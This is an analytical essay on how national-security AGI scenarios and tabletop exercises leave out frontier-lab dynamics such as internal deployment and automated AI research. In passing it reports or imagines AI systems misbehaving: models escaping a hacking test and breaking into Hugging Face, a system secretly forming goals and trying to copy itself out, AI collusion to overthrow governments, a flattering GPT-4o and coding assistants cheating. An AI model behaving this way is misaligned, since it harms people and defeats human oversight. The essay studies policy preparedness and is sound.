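# What national-security AGI scenarios leave out about the AI labs

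## What happens inside a frontier AI lab, and which scenarios are at issue?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do any intellectual task a human can. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build the most capable general AI models, are trying to create it. Since AGI could shift military and economic power between countries, think tanks and governments have started to prepare officials for it with scenarios, which are written accounts of possible futures or exercises in which officials respond to an invented crisis. Many of these scenarios begin when AGI already exists or a crisis is under way. Forecasters who work on AI safety tend to place the decisive events earlier, inside the labs, when outsiders see little of what is going on. If they are right, officials who use these scenarios are practising for events that come after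 the important choices.

The definition of AGI given here is the one in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report for RAND, an American policy research organisation with a long history of work for the military. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which Mitre and Predd also wrote for RAND, defines AGI more loosely, as human-level or better cognition across a wide variety of tasks. A system could meet that looser definition and still fail at some things people do, so two authors can look at the same system and date AGI years apart.

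### From experiment to release

Here, "lab dynamics" refers to four disputed questions about the labs: how much AI speeds up AI research, how the labs use models before release, how they divide their computing power, and how much a few people decide. The easiest way to see where each question fits is to follow a single model.

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, a system that learns from enormous amounts of text and produces text. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026. Newer models have since overtaken it, but it is a good example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's public document on the model's abilities and risks, describes part of what happened before the announcement.

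Researchers begin developing a model by trying new training methods at small scale, because a full training run costs too much to repeat for every idea. AI models now do part of this work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, lists uses already current in early 2025: writing the software that trains and runs AI, helping to design chips, and producing and sorting training data. Using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems is called AI R&D automation.

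Forecasts depend on the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progresses than it would without AI's help. A speed-up of two means two years' progress in one year. Anthropic's safety policy uses a speed-up of roughly two as a threshold, counting only the acceleration caused by AI and not by hiring people or buying machines. The company also cautions against inferring the speed-up from programmers' output. Staff who write twice as much code do not double the pace of progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. An intelligence explosion would occur if AI's help compressed years of progress into months or less.

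Training has two parts. In pretraining, Mythos Preview learned from internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, so older models contributed to the new one even at this stage. Post-training then shaped it into an assistant that behaves as Anthropic wants. During training, engineers saved snapshots of the unfinished model and tested them. They also tested a version without safeguards, because refusals of dangerous requests may hide what a model can do.

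All of this requires compute, the hardware and machine time used to train, test and run AI models. Compute allocation, which affects every stage, is how a lab divides that supply among training, experiments, AI research agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), safety work and customers. Chips that are serving customers can't run experiments at the same time, so a lab that serves fewer customers can do more research on the same machines.

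A lab's own staff usually work with a model before the lab sells it. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. (Stix and colleagues define the term more narrowly, to cover only systems that nobody outside the developer can use.) With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. This time, early signs of a large jump in ability worried the company, so for 24 hours it let only a small group try the model and kept it out of the tools in which an AI acts on company systems with some independence. Specialists in alignment (making models behave as intended), the inner workings of models, and security ran about a dozen quick checks. Anthropic then lifted the restrictions, and the first early version went into internal use on February 24, 2026,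 six weeks before the company announced the model.

Six weeks is short, and Stix and colleagues expect such periods to grow for commercial reasons. Researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, so a model that can do their work may earn more inside the company than on sale. The lab that is furthest ahead gains most from keeping such a model internal. They think some of the most advanced systems may only ever be used internally, and that policymakers who attend only to what companies release would have a "serious blind spot". Mythos Preview fits this forecast only in part. Anthropic kept it off general sale, but said this was because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it shared the model with selected organisations so that they could use that skill for defence.

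Anthropic's research leadership reviewed the findings of the 24-hour check before the model went into wider internal use. A single official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, has the final say on how a new model changes the company's published assessment of catastrophic risk. The assessment informs release decisions and, according to Anthropic, decisions about whether to continue training. The company itself chose to withhold the model from general sale, which even its voluntary safety policy did not require. Decisions by small groups in labs are choices like these, in which a handful of people decide whether to train, use internally, release or stop, and others live with the result. In this case, some people outside the company also had access to the model, including testers from government organisations and pilot users who had early versions.

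One company's account of one model cannot establish what other labs do. Stix and colleagues point to a significant information gap about internal deployment across the industry, and the 24-hour check was new even at Anthropic. The order of events is safer to generalise, since someone has to build and test a model before anyone can buy it.

Release, the last stage, is also no longer a single event. Anthropic later issued another model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes to a small number of trusted partners. So even after a release, the publicly available version may be a poor guide to the model's full capabilities.

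### Two kinds of scenario

Defence and foreign-policy think tanks and governments write security scenarios to prepare officials. In a prominent example, the RAND report of July 2025, Pavel and colleagues sort eight futures by whether one actor or several develop AGI and by who comes out stronger. A halt to development is one of the possible outcomes. They take it as given that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and ask what could follow. To stipulate something in a scenario is to take it as given without saying how it came about.

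Other security scenarios are exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND series called "Day After AGI". Each scenario presents an acute crisis for American national or economic security, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a day of scenario work in spring 2025. It led to *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from CIGI, a Canadian think tank on international governance.

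AI-safety scenarios come from forecasters who mainly worry that people will lose control of advanced AI, or that someone will use it to seize power. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), follows a fictional lab, OpenBrain, that concentrates on models that can speed up AI research. While the public has Agent-0, the lab is already developing Agent-1 internally, a model that is especially good at helping with research.

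Pavel and colleagues cite *AI 2027* at the start of their report as one of several detailed scenarios of how AGI might develop, but their own aim is to show policymakers the breadth of possible outcomes. There is also a reason to begin scenarios after AGI has been reached. Mitre and Predd suggest that the moment a company reaches AGI may be unknowable, and that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and militaries whether that moment comes today or tomorrow. On that view, a planner can do useful work without a theory of what goes on in the labs, though whether this is true depends on what the plan is for.

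### How a plan fails through something it leaves out

Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for the size of the possible impact, not for likelihood, and offer them to expose assumptions rather than to predict the future. They drew on a method that RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planners could no longer extend current trends into one likely future. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans. An assumption is important if its negation would significantly change those plans.

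The method has five steps. Planners list the important assumptions and ask which could plausibly fail within the planning period. For each of those, they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show the assumption becoming more or less secure. They then look for actions that would help keep the assumption true and actions that would leave them better placed if it failed.

Organisations rarely write down all their assumptions. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of a first date. The host has thought about the table, the weather and the car, but has never asked whether the guest eats seafood. The evening can go wrong even if every assumption the host did consider is correct. The book also describes a manufacturing company whose plans, in late 2000, appeared to assume that the long economic boom would continue. The head of planning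 was surprised to hear it put that way, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn.

Planners sometimes leave out a possibility because they have dismissed it. Dewar's book opens with American officers who met in 1940 to list events that could lead to war and dismissed a suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling on the same tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

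A scenario that opens on the day after AGI may rest on several unstated assumptions about labs. One is that the models on sale show roughly how far AI has advanced. Another is that progress will continue at a pace officials can follow. A third is that governments will have warning time, the period between learning of a development and losing the ability to affect it. Officials in the scenario get the news at the start, which assumes that real officials would get it while they could still act. Unless someone states these assumptions, nobody will set signposts for them.

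This argument has a limit, which also comes from Dewar. Any significant plan rests on dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of which either matter little to the plan or are in no danger of failing. A scenario that included everything would be useless. It is therefore easy to show that a scenario leaves something out, but this proves little until someone shows that the omission matters.

### Three versions of the claim

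The claim to be examined is that security scenarios largely omit lab dynamics. It can mean three things, which call for different evidence.

The claim that these scenarios leave out the labs may mean that the labs are missing altogether. Reading the scenarios is enough to check this, and it is not true of every one. In "The AGI Coup", one of RAND's eight futures, the use of AI systems for AI research and development sets off a period of rapid growth in capabilities. It remains open how often such passages occur and which of the four dynamics they cover. A scenario can mention faster research without covering who gets the compute or who decides to release a model.

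A scenario may also mention the labs without letting them affect what happens. To test for this, a reader can remove the passage about the labs and check whether any later event, or any choice that officials face, would change. If none would, the scenario has named a lab dynamic without using it. Reading the scenarios and exercises is enough to settle this too, though it takes more judgement than a word search.

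The version of the claim that matters for governments is that leaving out the labs makes the advice worse. Establishing this requires evidence that a given dynamic is real and large enough to matter, and an argument that a government that took it into account would act differently or sooner. Reading the scenarios can't settle the question. These requirements apply the 1993 test of an important assumption to scenarios, and the answer may differ from one scenario to another. An exercise on how Washington should respond to a Chinese threat against Taiwan may lose nothing by omitting the preceding months of lab work. An exercise on when the government should ask for access to unreleased models would lose most of its subject.

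## What part do labs play in written national-security scenarios?

Labs play a large part in some written national-security scenarios and almost none in others. The difference seems to depend more on the question the writers set out to answer than on how much they knew about AI.

Five works from 2025 and 2026 show the range of these scenarios. Two come from American think tanks that work on defence: the eight futures by Pavel and colleagues at RAND, and *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. Two involved governments: CIGI's report on its workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office, and the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which gives British departments a common set of futures to test their policies against. The fifth, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage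 and colleagues, 2025), is a collection of papers that RAND commissioned jointly with Perry World House, an international affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

### How the grades work

Each work gets one of three grades on each lab dynamic. The grade is "absent" if the text does not raise the dynamic, "mentioned" if the story and the officials' choices would stay the same without the passage that raises it, and "changes the outcome" if either would change. A set of scenarios gets the highest grade that any one of its scenarios earns, which favours the security writers.

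The dynamics overlap, so grading them requires rules about what counts towards each. A passage about AI doing AI research counts towards research speed-up, but it also counts towards internal deployment only if the text distinguishes between what the developer has and what outsiders have. Compute allocation means how a lab divides its own supply, so a country's total stock of chips does not count. A passage counts towards decisions by small groups only if it describes people inside a lab making a choice, not just "companies" racing.

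| Work | Research speed-up | Internal deployment | Compute allocation | Small groups in labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues, eight futures | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| CNAS, executive summary and introduction | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Kreps's own paper in Kreps and colleagues | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| CIGI, five scenarios | Changes the outcome | Changes the outcome | Absent | Changes the outcome |
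| Government Office for Science, five scenarios | Changes the outcome | Changes the outcome | Absent | Mentioned |

Kreps's paper is an argument and has no plot, so the test there is whether her conclusion would survive the deletion.

### Counting the actors that have AGI

Pavel and colleagues sketched some futures based on the published literature, then tried them out in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. Most interviewees were AI experts. Their comments and further reading led to the final eight futures.

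The scenarios vary along two axes, how centralised AGI development is and what the geopolitical result is. There are four possible results: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives.

When several actors develop AGI, the United States may still come out ahead, as it does in "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" because it and its allies adopt AGI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China end up with roughly equal systems and a precarious military balance. In "The Wild Frontier", chips and models spread so widely that corporations, criminals and political radicals also have AGI, and governments everywhere lose power. In "The Corked Bottle", a serious AI accident leads to a treaty restricting development, which the United States and China both sign but find ways around.

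The United States leads alone in "The New '90s". China is the sole leader in "Authoritarian Advantage", where AGI suits a centralised state that watches its citizens closely. In "The AGI Coup", the AI systems take over. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears that the growing American lead will leave it behind for good and takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan.

The first axis is in effect the number of actors, which Pavel and colleagues explain by external conditions. Few actors can compete if training is expensive or governments restrict chips. More can if a breakthrough makes training cheap, thieves steal models or developers give them away. The framework treats each actor as a single unit. The "one actor" can be a company, a government or a partnership of the two, and nothing in the framework depends on what that actor does with its models before anyone else gets them.

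This matters because the number of actors, as CIGI treats it, is partly a result of what happens inside them. CIGI's list of factors that could leave one developer far ahead starts with a project that automates AI R&D, has a lot of compute, and so packs decades of progress into a few months. If that can happen, "Cold War 2" may not last, because two rivals with equal systems would stay equal only until one automated its research sooner or more fully than the other. Pavel and colleagues note that their axes affect each other, for example when cheaper training lets in new developers, but they do not consider how automated research could reduce the number of leading developers.

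The CNAS report assumes a world in which AGI exists or is imminent, and considers five ways it could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. It then examines the choices governments would face in four phases defined by the two countries' progress. At first both are pursuing AGI, then one is close to it, then one has it, and finally both do.

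In each of the four phases, a state owns the AGI. But an American AGI would probably come from a company, which could have the system for some time before the government had it or knew what it could do. The phases leave out that interval. CNAS does stress that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and that this might prove unworkable or too expensive, but it doesn't explain how AGI would pass from a lab to a state.

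### Where a lead comes from

The consequences are easiest to see in "The New '90s", where the rest of the world is more than a year behind the United States in creating AGI and years behind in applying it. Pavel and colleagues offer several possible reasons, all of which concern what held other countries back. Export controls may have kept China from amassing enough compute, the American government may have made labs protect their models from theft, or foreign developers may have failed to find a technical approach that gets round their shortage of compute. The American AGIs accelerate research and development in materials science, biology and additive manufacturing, but the scenario does not list AI research among these fields.

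Leaving out the research speed-up matters because the value of a lead depends on it. A one-year lead is worth two years of progress at the old pace if research runs twice as fast, and ten years if it runs ten times as fast. China might try to close a two-year gap but conclude that it could never close a ten-year one, which is the fear that sets off "Mushroom Cloud Computing". An official who reads only that the lead is "more than a year" cannot tell which of these situations to prepare for.

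Pavel and colleagues report in a background section that many people in the industry talk of an impending "intelligence explosion", and cite an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. They define it as a moment when productivity gains from AI make innovation accelerate across many fields, which is broader than AI speeding up its own development. They advise policymakers to watch for improvements in capability and to be ready for a takeoff. They say little about the idea after that. It is not an axis, and their conclusion names six other factors as shaping AGI futures: centralisation, competition with China, relations between states and companies, capacity for governance, alignment, and economic and social disruption.

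The exception is "The AGI Coup", which has the most borderline grade in the table. In one sentence of the scenario, automated research produces "clearly superhuman systems". Without that sentence, companies would still be racing to build AGI that does complex work at superhuman speed, and they would still develop it hastily and lose control of it. Pavel and colleagues list the scenario's assumptions, which are that capable AI can come to pursue goals against humanity's interests, that oversight and technical safeguards fail, that AI systems can collude, and that together they can overthrow governments. The list does not include fast research. The grade is therefore only "mentioned", but a reader who doubts that AI could overthrow a government without a burst of automated research beforehand would have reason to raise the grade.

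In the Canadian and British sets, automated research separates some futures from others. In CIGI's "Precarious Precipice", AI greatly speeds up the work of AI engineers, but the remaining problems get harder, which roughly cancels the gain, and AI is still short of AGI in 2030. In "Hypercompetition" and "Hyperpower", each advance in automated research speeds up the next. This produces AGI and, soon afterwards, artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks. CIGI deliberately left out a future that stops at AGI. It reasoned that a developer could run many fast copies of the system at once and would pass through that stage almost immediately.

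CIGI's advice changes with the scenario. For "Precarious Precipice", it recommends that governments monitor and control AI research to prevent a sudden jump, and build the means to slow or pause development. This advice only makes sense if research could cause the jump. For "AI Stall", where progress has nearly stopped, it recommends spreading the use of AI, helping displaced workers and strengthening defences against misuse.

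The Government Office for Science's scenarios also differ in how far AI automates AI R&D. In the two slowest futures, AI accelerates the work without fully automating it. In the two middle ones, AI agents do a large proportion of it, but returns diminish because compute and high-quality data are scarce. In "Take-Off", the jump in ability comes mainly from automated R&D, which sets off rapid recursive improvement. From 2029, the leading systems in that scenario outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

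Neither set contains much evidence that research would accelerate in this way. In both, the acceleration happens in some futures and fades or stalls in others. This is a reasonable way to handle a disputed question, and it shows that a set of scenarios can include an intelligence explosion without predicting one. The Government Office for Science asks departments to work out what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching, and the share of AI research done by AI is an obvious candidate.

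### What outsiders can see

Whether a government notices faster research depends partly on what labs keep to themselves. In her paper, Kreps treats this kind of uncertainty as the main danger. She argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long, murky period before AGI, when none of them is sure what the others have or intend. Fast, visible development could therefore be safer than slow, hidden development. One cause of the uncertainty is that progress in AI lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, which are much harder for outsiders to measure than missile stockpiles.

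To get from there to her conclusion, she assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and rival companies can follow progress through published evaluations, disclosures about models and the scale of training. This assumption about labs is open to doubt, because published results can trail what a lab already has. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. A six-week delay would hardly matter on her timetable, which puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. It would matter more on the timetable of Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, who predicts in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

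The paper is graded "mentioned" for internal deployment because lab secrecy is only one of several sources of uncertainty in it. States also misread each other's intentions and red lines. Kreps could reach the same conclusion without the sentence about proprietary code.

Brundage looks at labs more directly and argues that competition leads companies to cut corners. As evidence, he points to the shorter period before release. The documents that companies publish with new models describe outside testing that lasts a few days to a few weeks, while two years earlier companies sometimes held a model for many months. He concedes that more mature safety procedures could explain some of the change. But if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing a larger share of the faults they know about, or could easily find, before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that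 flattered its users, and widely available coding assistants continued to cheat on problems.

This seems to contradict Stix and colleagues, who expect labs to keep their best models internal for longer, but both can be right. The length of an outside test does not show how long a lab's own staff have been using a model. Competition could shorten outside tests while lengthening internal use, because a company in a hurry has good reason to use a new model for its own research as soon as it can.

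CNAS concedes that its four phases might blur together if the arrival of AGI is "neither discrete nor observable". That is a large concession, because advice that differs by phase helps only officials who know which phase they are in. CNAS recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. To help, this tracking would have to cover systems the labs had not yet released, because officials who tracked only released systems could be a phase behind.

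In the British "Take-Off", the leading American companies have joined a partnership with their government, and the partnership uses millions of the most capable AI workers to extend its lead. The US government gets the newest systems first. Its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public has systems about six months behind the frontier. Without this gap between insiders and outsiders, the partnership's advantage would shrink, and British officials could examine the best systems on the open market instead of having to bargain for access.

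CIGI's "Hyperpower" scenario reaches a similar result in a different way. The single developer uses its advanced AI to build still better AI and to undermine its competitors' progress, so nobody catches up. For "Hypercompetition", CIGI also recommends bringing AI companies under democratic control before they create superintelligence, because afterwards the companies might be able to take control of the government.

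### Who decides, and who gets the compute

Among the works in the table, only CIGI's gives people inside a company a decisive role. In one version of "Hypercompetition", two American companies, two Chinese companies and one from another country have each built a superintelligence they can control. A small group, such as the chief executive and some close colleagues, controls each system. Governments either leave the companies alone or have come under their control. The danger to everyone else depends heavily on the motives of these few people, some of whom may be aggressive or hold extremist views, and on the risks they will take to dominate the others.

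CIGI's recommendations therefore include checks within companies to stop a chief executive and allies from taking control of an AI system, and protection for whistleblowers who disclose dangerous systems or practices. The checks would have no purpose if the small group were removed from the scenario. CIGI considers it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence by 2030. It includes the possibility because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it, and because officials should know what could go wrong even if those efforts succeed.

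In "Take-Off", a scenario from the British Government Office for Science, the leading AI system secretly develops its own goals and ends up controlling critical systems because safety concerns "were dismissed" in the rush to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server. The scenario does not identify who raised the concerns or who dismissed them. The plot would be the same whether three executives or a large committee dismissed them, so its grade is "mentioned". RAND's "The AGI Coup" includes even less about the companies. They develop AI hastily, but the scenario describes no dispute inside them and no one who could have decided otherwise.

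Compute allocation within labs is the one dynamic that none of these works covers, though several discuss compute at length. Pavel and colleagues treat compute as something countries acquire or deny to each other, with export controls as the main lever. In the British "Augmented Growth", compute is so scarce that organisations have to choose carefully where to use AI, but these organisations are customers rather than labs. "Slow Burn" comes closest. After a fall in the market, its frontier developers shift from pure software advances to building infrastructure and making products from existing models, but the text does not link this change in priorities to how labs divide their compute. CIGI lists the relative contributions of compute used for training and for running models among its uncertainties, but mostly leaves such variables out of its scenarios.

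A country's total chip count does not show whether the chips are serving customers or running research agents. "Take-Off" includes millions of AI workers, a growing lead and widespread public use of slightly older systems. All of these need compute, and how quickly research accelerates would presumably depend on how much compute is left for research.

### Why informed writers left the labs out

Ignorance probably doesn't explain what the RAND report leaves out. Pavel and colleagues interviewed mostly AI experts, and they cite both *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner. They also warn that their scenarios may reflect the experts' focus on the technical side of AI at the expense of other factors.

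The interview questions suggest a better explanation. Interviewers asked whether recent advances were leading towards AGI, then described several outcomes for its governance, such as an age of discovery under human control, a halt, dominance by one country, or anarchy. They asked which outcome was most likely and which was preferable. They also asked what would follow if the private sector led development while the government struggled to understand or influence it, and what would follow if the government took over. These last two questions involve the labs, but they are about who governs AGI. The interviewers did not ask how fast AI might improve itself or what companies do with unreleased models. Experts could have raised these topics themselves when asked what other scenarios policymakers should consider.

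The writers' choice of what to vary probably mattered too. The Canadian and British sets both have an axis for how quickly AI improves, and a writer who must explain why progress is faster in one future than in another will soon need to consider AI that does research. RAND and CNAS take AGI as given and ask who benefits, so the question does not come up in the same way. Five works are too few to establish a general pattern, and CIGI's list of comparable studies includes others from RAND and the OECD.

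Contact with AI-safety forecasters may also be part of the explanation. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published five AI scenarios in July 2025. While writing them, it gathered informal feedback through contact with existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, and joined a study group in which researchers from civil society organisations criticised each other's work. CIGI cites the safety literature on intelligence explosions and on small groups that seize power. The Government Office for Science worked with the UK's AI Security Institute. But Pavel and colleagues drew on some of the same writing and used it differently, so familiarity with it cannot be the whole explanation.

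RAND's choice has a fair defence, because every added variable multiplies the number of futures, and any set short enough for officials to read in an afternoon will omit something important. RAND's two levels of centralisation and four outcomes make eight futures, and a third axis with slow, steady and explosive progress would make 24. CIGI combined five trajectories for capability, two levels of controllability and three numbers of leading actors, which gave 30 combinations. It kept five, which meant dropping AGI as a separate stage. For the original version of the British set, five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five.

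Even the scenario sets that give labs the most influence begin late. CIGI's five narratives all open in 2030, and in three of them superintelligence already exists. In "Hypercompetition", companies control it, and their governments have either decided not to take control of the companies or tried and failed. CIGI covers this in one sentence of background, although it was probably the most important decision in the scenario for the officials who read it.

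## What part do labs play in crisis exercises for officials?

Most published crisis exercises either leave out the labs or bring one in late, with news that officials have to react to. Yet the players often ask for information that only a lab could give them, and those requests are better evidence of a gap in the exercises than the scripts are.

### How a "Day After AGI" exercise works

RAND designed these exercises to last two hours and need no preparation, so that it could run each one many times with different people. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the method in detail in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. In the standard version, 10 to 16 players take the roles of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. Players represent the interests of their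 assigned post but don't have to imitate the person who holds it.

An expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and answers their questions. The simulated National Security Advisor then leads a discussion of what the government should aim for and what it could do. In the second turn, the expert briefs the players on how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. The players recommend a course of action to the President and reconsider their first response. Notetakers record which issues the decisions depended on, what capabilities the players wished the government had, and which plans, or "playbooks", they wanted to have ready.

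Nobody in this exercise plays a lab, so players learn about a company only from the briefing and can question only the briefer. A real chief executive could bargain, exaggerate or refuse to answer, and officials get no practice in dealing with that.

The exercises take place 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the scenario specifies otherwise, players assume that technology and politics are much as they are today. This keeps a two-hour exercise manageable, but it also leaves any speed-up in AI research out of the background. If AI research had become several times faster by then, the technology that players have to hold constant would be the first thing to change.

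Smith and colleagues start with a crisis because they think the effects of AGI are too large and too uncertain for the American government to deal with mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through responses to incidents, so they prepare officials for incidents. Even if they are right, the incident could begin in a lab. If a company discovered an unreleased model copying itself to outside servers, officials would face a crisis earlier than the one Smith and colleagues start with.

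The method allows some discussion of events before the crisis. Some groups "backcast", or work backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it or softened its effects. When two of the Robot Insurgency groups did this, they discussed whether manufacturers could build shutdown switches into robots and other networked products, and what that would mean for security and civil rights.

In autumn 2025, Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours.

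### A company that claims to have AGI

Two Moonshots gives a lab a larger part than any other exercise RAND has published for American officials. RAND ran it six times, with 60 to 96 players in total if the groups were the usual size. In the first turn, as Predd and colleagues describe it, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and it asks the government for direct support.

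By then the company has built the system, concluded that it counts as AGI and chosen to tell the government. The players had no part in these decisive steps. The company brings them the news, and they can decide only whether to believe it and how to respond.

Players struggled with the first of these decisions. China's timetable implied that AGI was within reach, and the American company said it had arrived, so in both turns officials had to judge a technical claim they had no established way to check. The company also had a motive to exaggerate, since it was asking for help. The needs Girven lists from the six runs include credible technical verification, a way for government to work with frontier labs, and the ability to act quickly.

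Players' recommendations depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Recommendations also depended on how much time players thought the government had, which depended on what each of them meant by "AGI". Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to hold China back or speed up American progress, while those who mainly feared AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

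The company had much of the information these players needed. Whether a lead lasts depends on how much the new system speeds up further AI research, and on whether the company's staff are already using it for that. The time left to act depends partly on how long the company has had the system. Officials who can't find these things out have to fall back on their own definition of AGI, roughly as these players did.

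Players wanted better information so that the government could understand frontier AI at home as well as abroad and quickly assess whether AGI gave its owner a durable advantage. But when they debated what was holding AI companies back, they talked about what the government could supply from outside. They often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give labs access to sensitive or even classified data. Predd and colleagues' summary does not cover how a lab divides the compute it already has.

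It is reasonable to present the lab as a messenger, because a government may well learn of AGI this way and officials should practise doubting a company that wants their support. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that countries' perceptions of whether AGI is feasible, and of whether it favours the first to get it, could become as critical as the technology itself. An exercise about perceptions can reasonably begin with a claim. But it gives officials no practice at handling the months before the claim, when they could have arranged to have someone inside the company who could check it.

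### Crises that begin outside the lab

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times in two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, officials learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

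The players struggled mainly because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They therefore asked for ways to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

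Some developer must have built the agents, but none appears in the synopsis. A lab that had noticed and reported its agents escaping might have told officials in the first turn which of two opposite policies to choose. Labs come up only when players look for technical help. Many players noted that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector, and some suggested quickly partnering with labs to analyse the rogue agents.

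Viral Uplift begins even further from the lab. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants. An AI-generated virus has escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether it would be more fruitful to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Restricting models would affect labs directly, but the choice that might have mattered most, whether to give anyone access to a model that can design a virus, comes before the exercise starts. (Girven also names a scenario called Cyber Surprise, without describing its plot.)

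A lab is central from the first turn in three exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, developed for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises, in which 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor appears with an equally capable model that anyone can download and run, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

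These officials had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks independently, so they had to rely on what the developer chose to share, which might be biased. Afterwards they asked for their own technical capacity and for a regular flow of information from developers, with public funding and procurement as leverage. American players in Two Moonshots had wanted something similar, although they faced a quite different crisis. The similar requests from separate exercises suggest that knowledge of labs affects officials' decisions.

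Labs are also missing from at least one recent exercise outside RAND. *Red Kraken* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a game that CSIS ran with members of two House committees in July 2026. The members played the United States against an AI agent that played China and was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. In a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software.

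CSIS introduces the game with a real incident from the same month, in which OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online AI community, to complete the task. That incident began with a lab's own test, but the game includes no lab. The omission may matter little in an exercise about protecting American transport from China, but it meant that the legislators did not practise for the kind of threat CSIS had just described.

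### When companies have a seat

RAND has put industry and officials in the same exercise before. It first used the "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation, then adapted it in the 1990s to attacks on computer networks. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes exercises in which representatives of the telecommunications and information systems industries took part alongside senior security officials.

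In the Business and Civil Society scenario, players take the roles of business and civil society leaders who face problems arising from AI, according to the discussion site Society Speaks, which summarizes RAND's April 2026 report. The National Security Council version leaves these leaders out. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) combines this scenario with another, Economic Crisis, and covers 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Most business leaders buy AI rather than build it, so the business roles do not necessarily include anyone from a lab.

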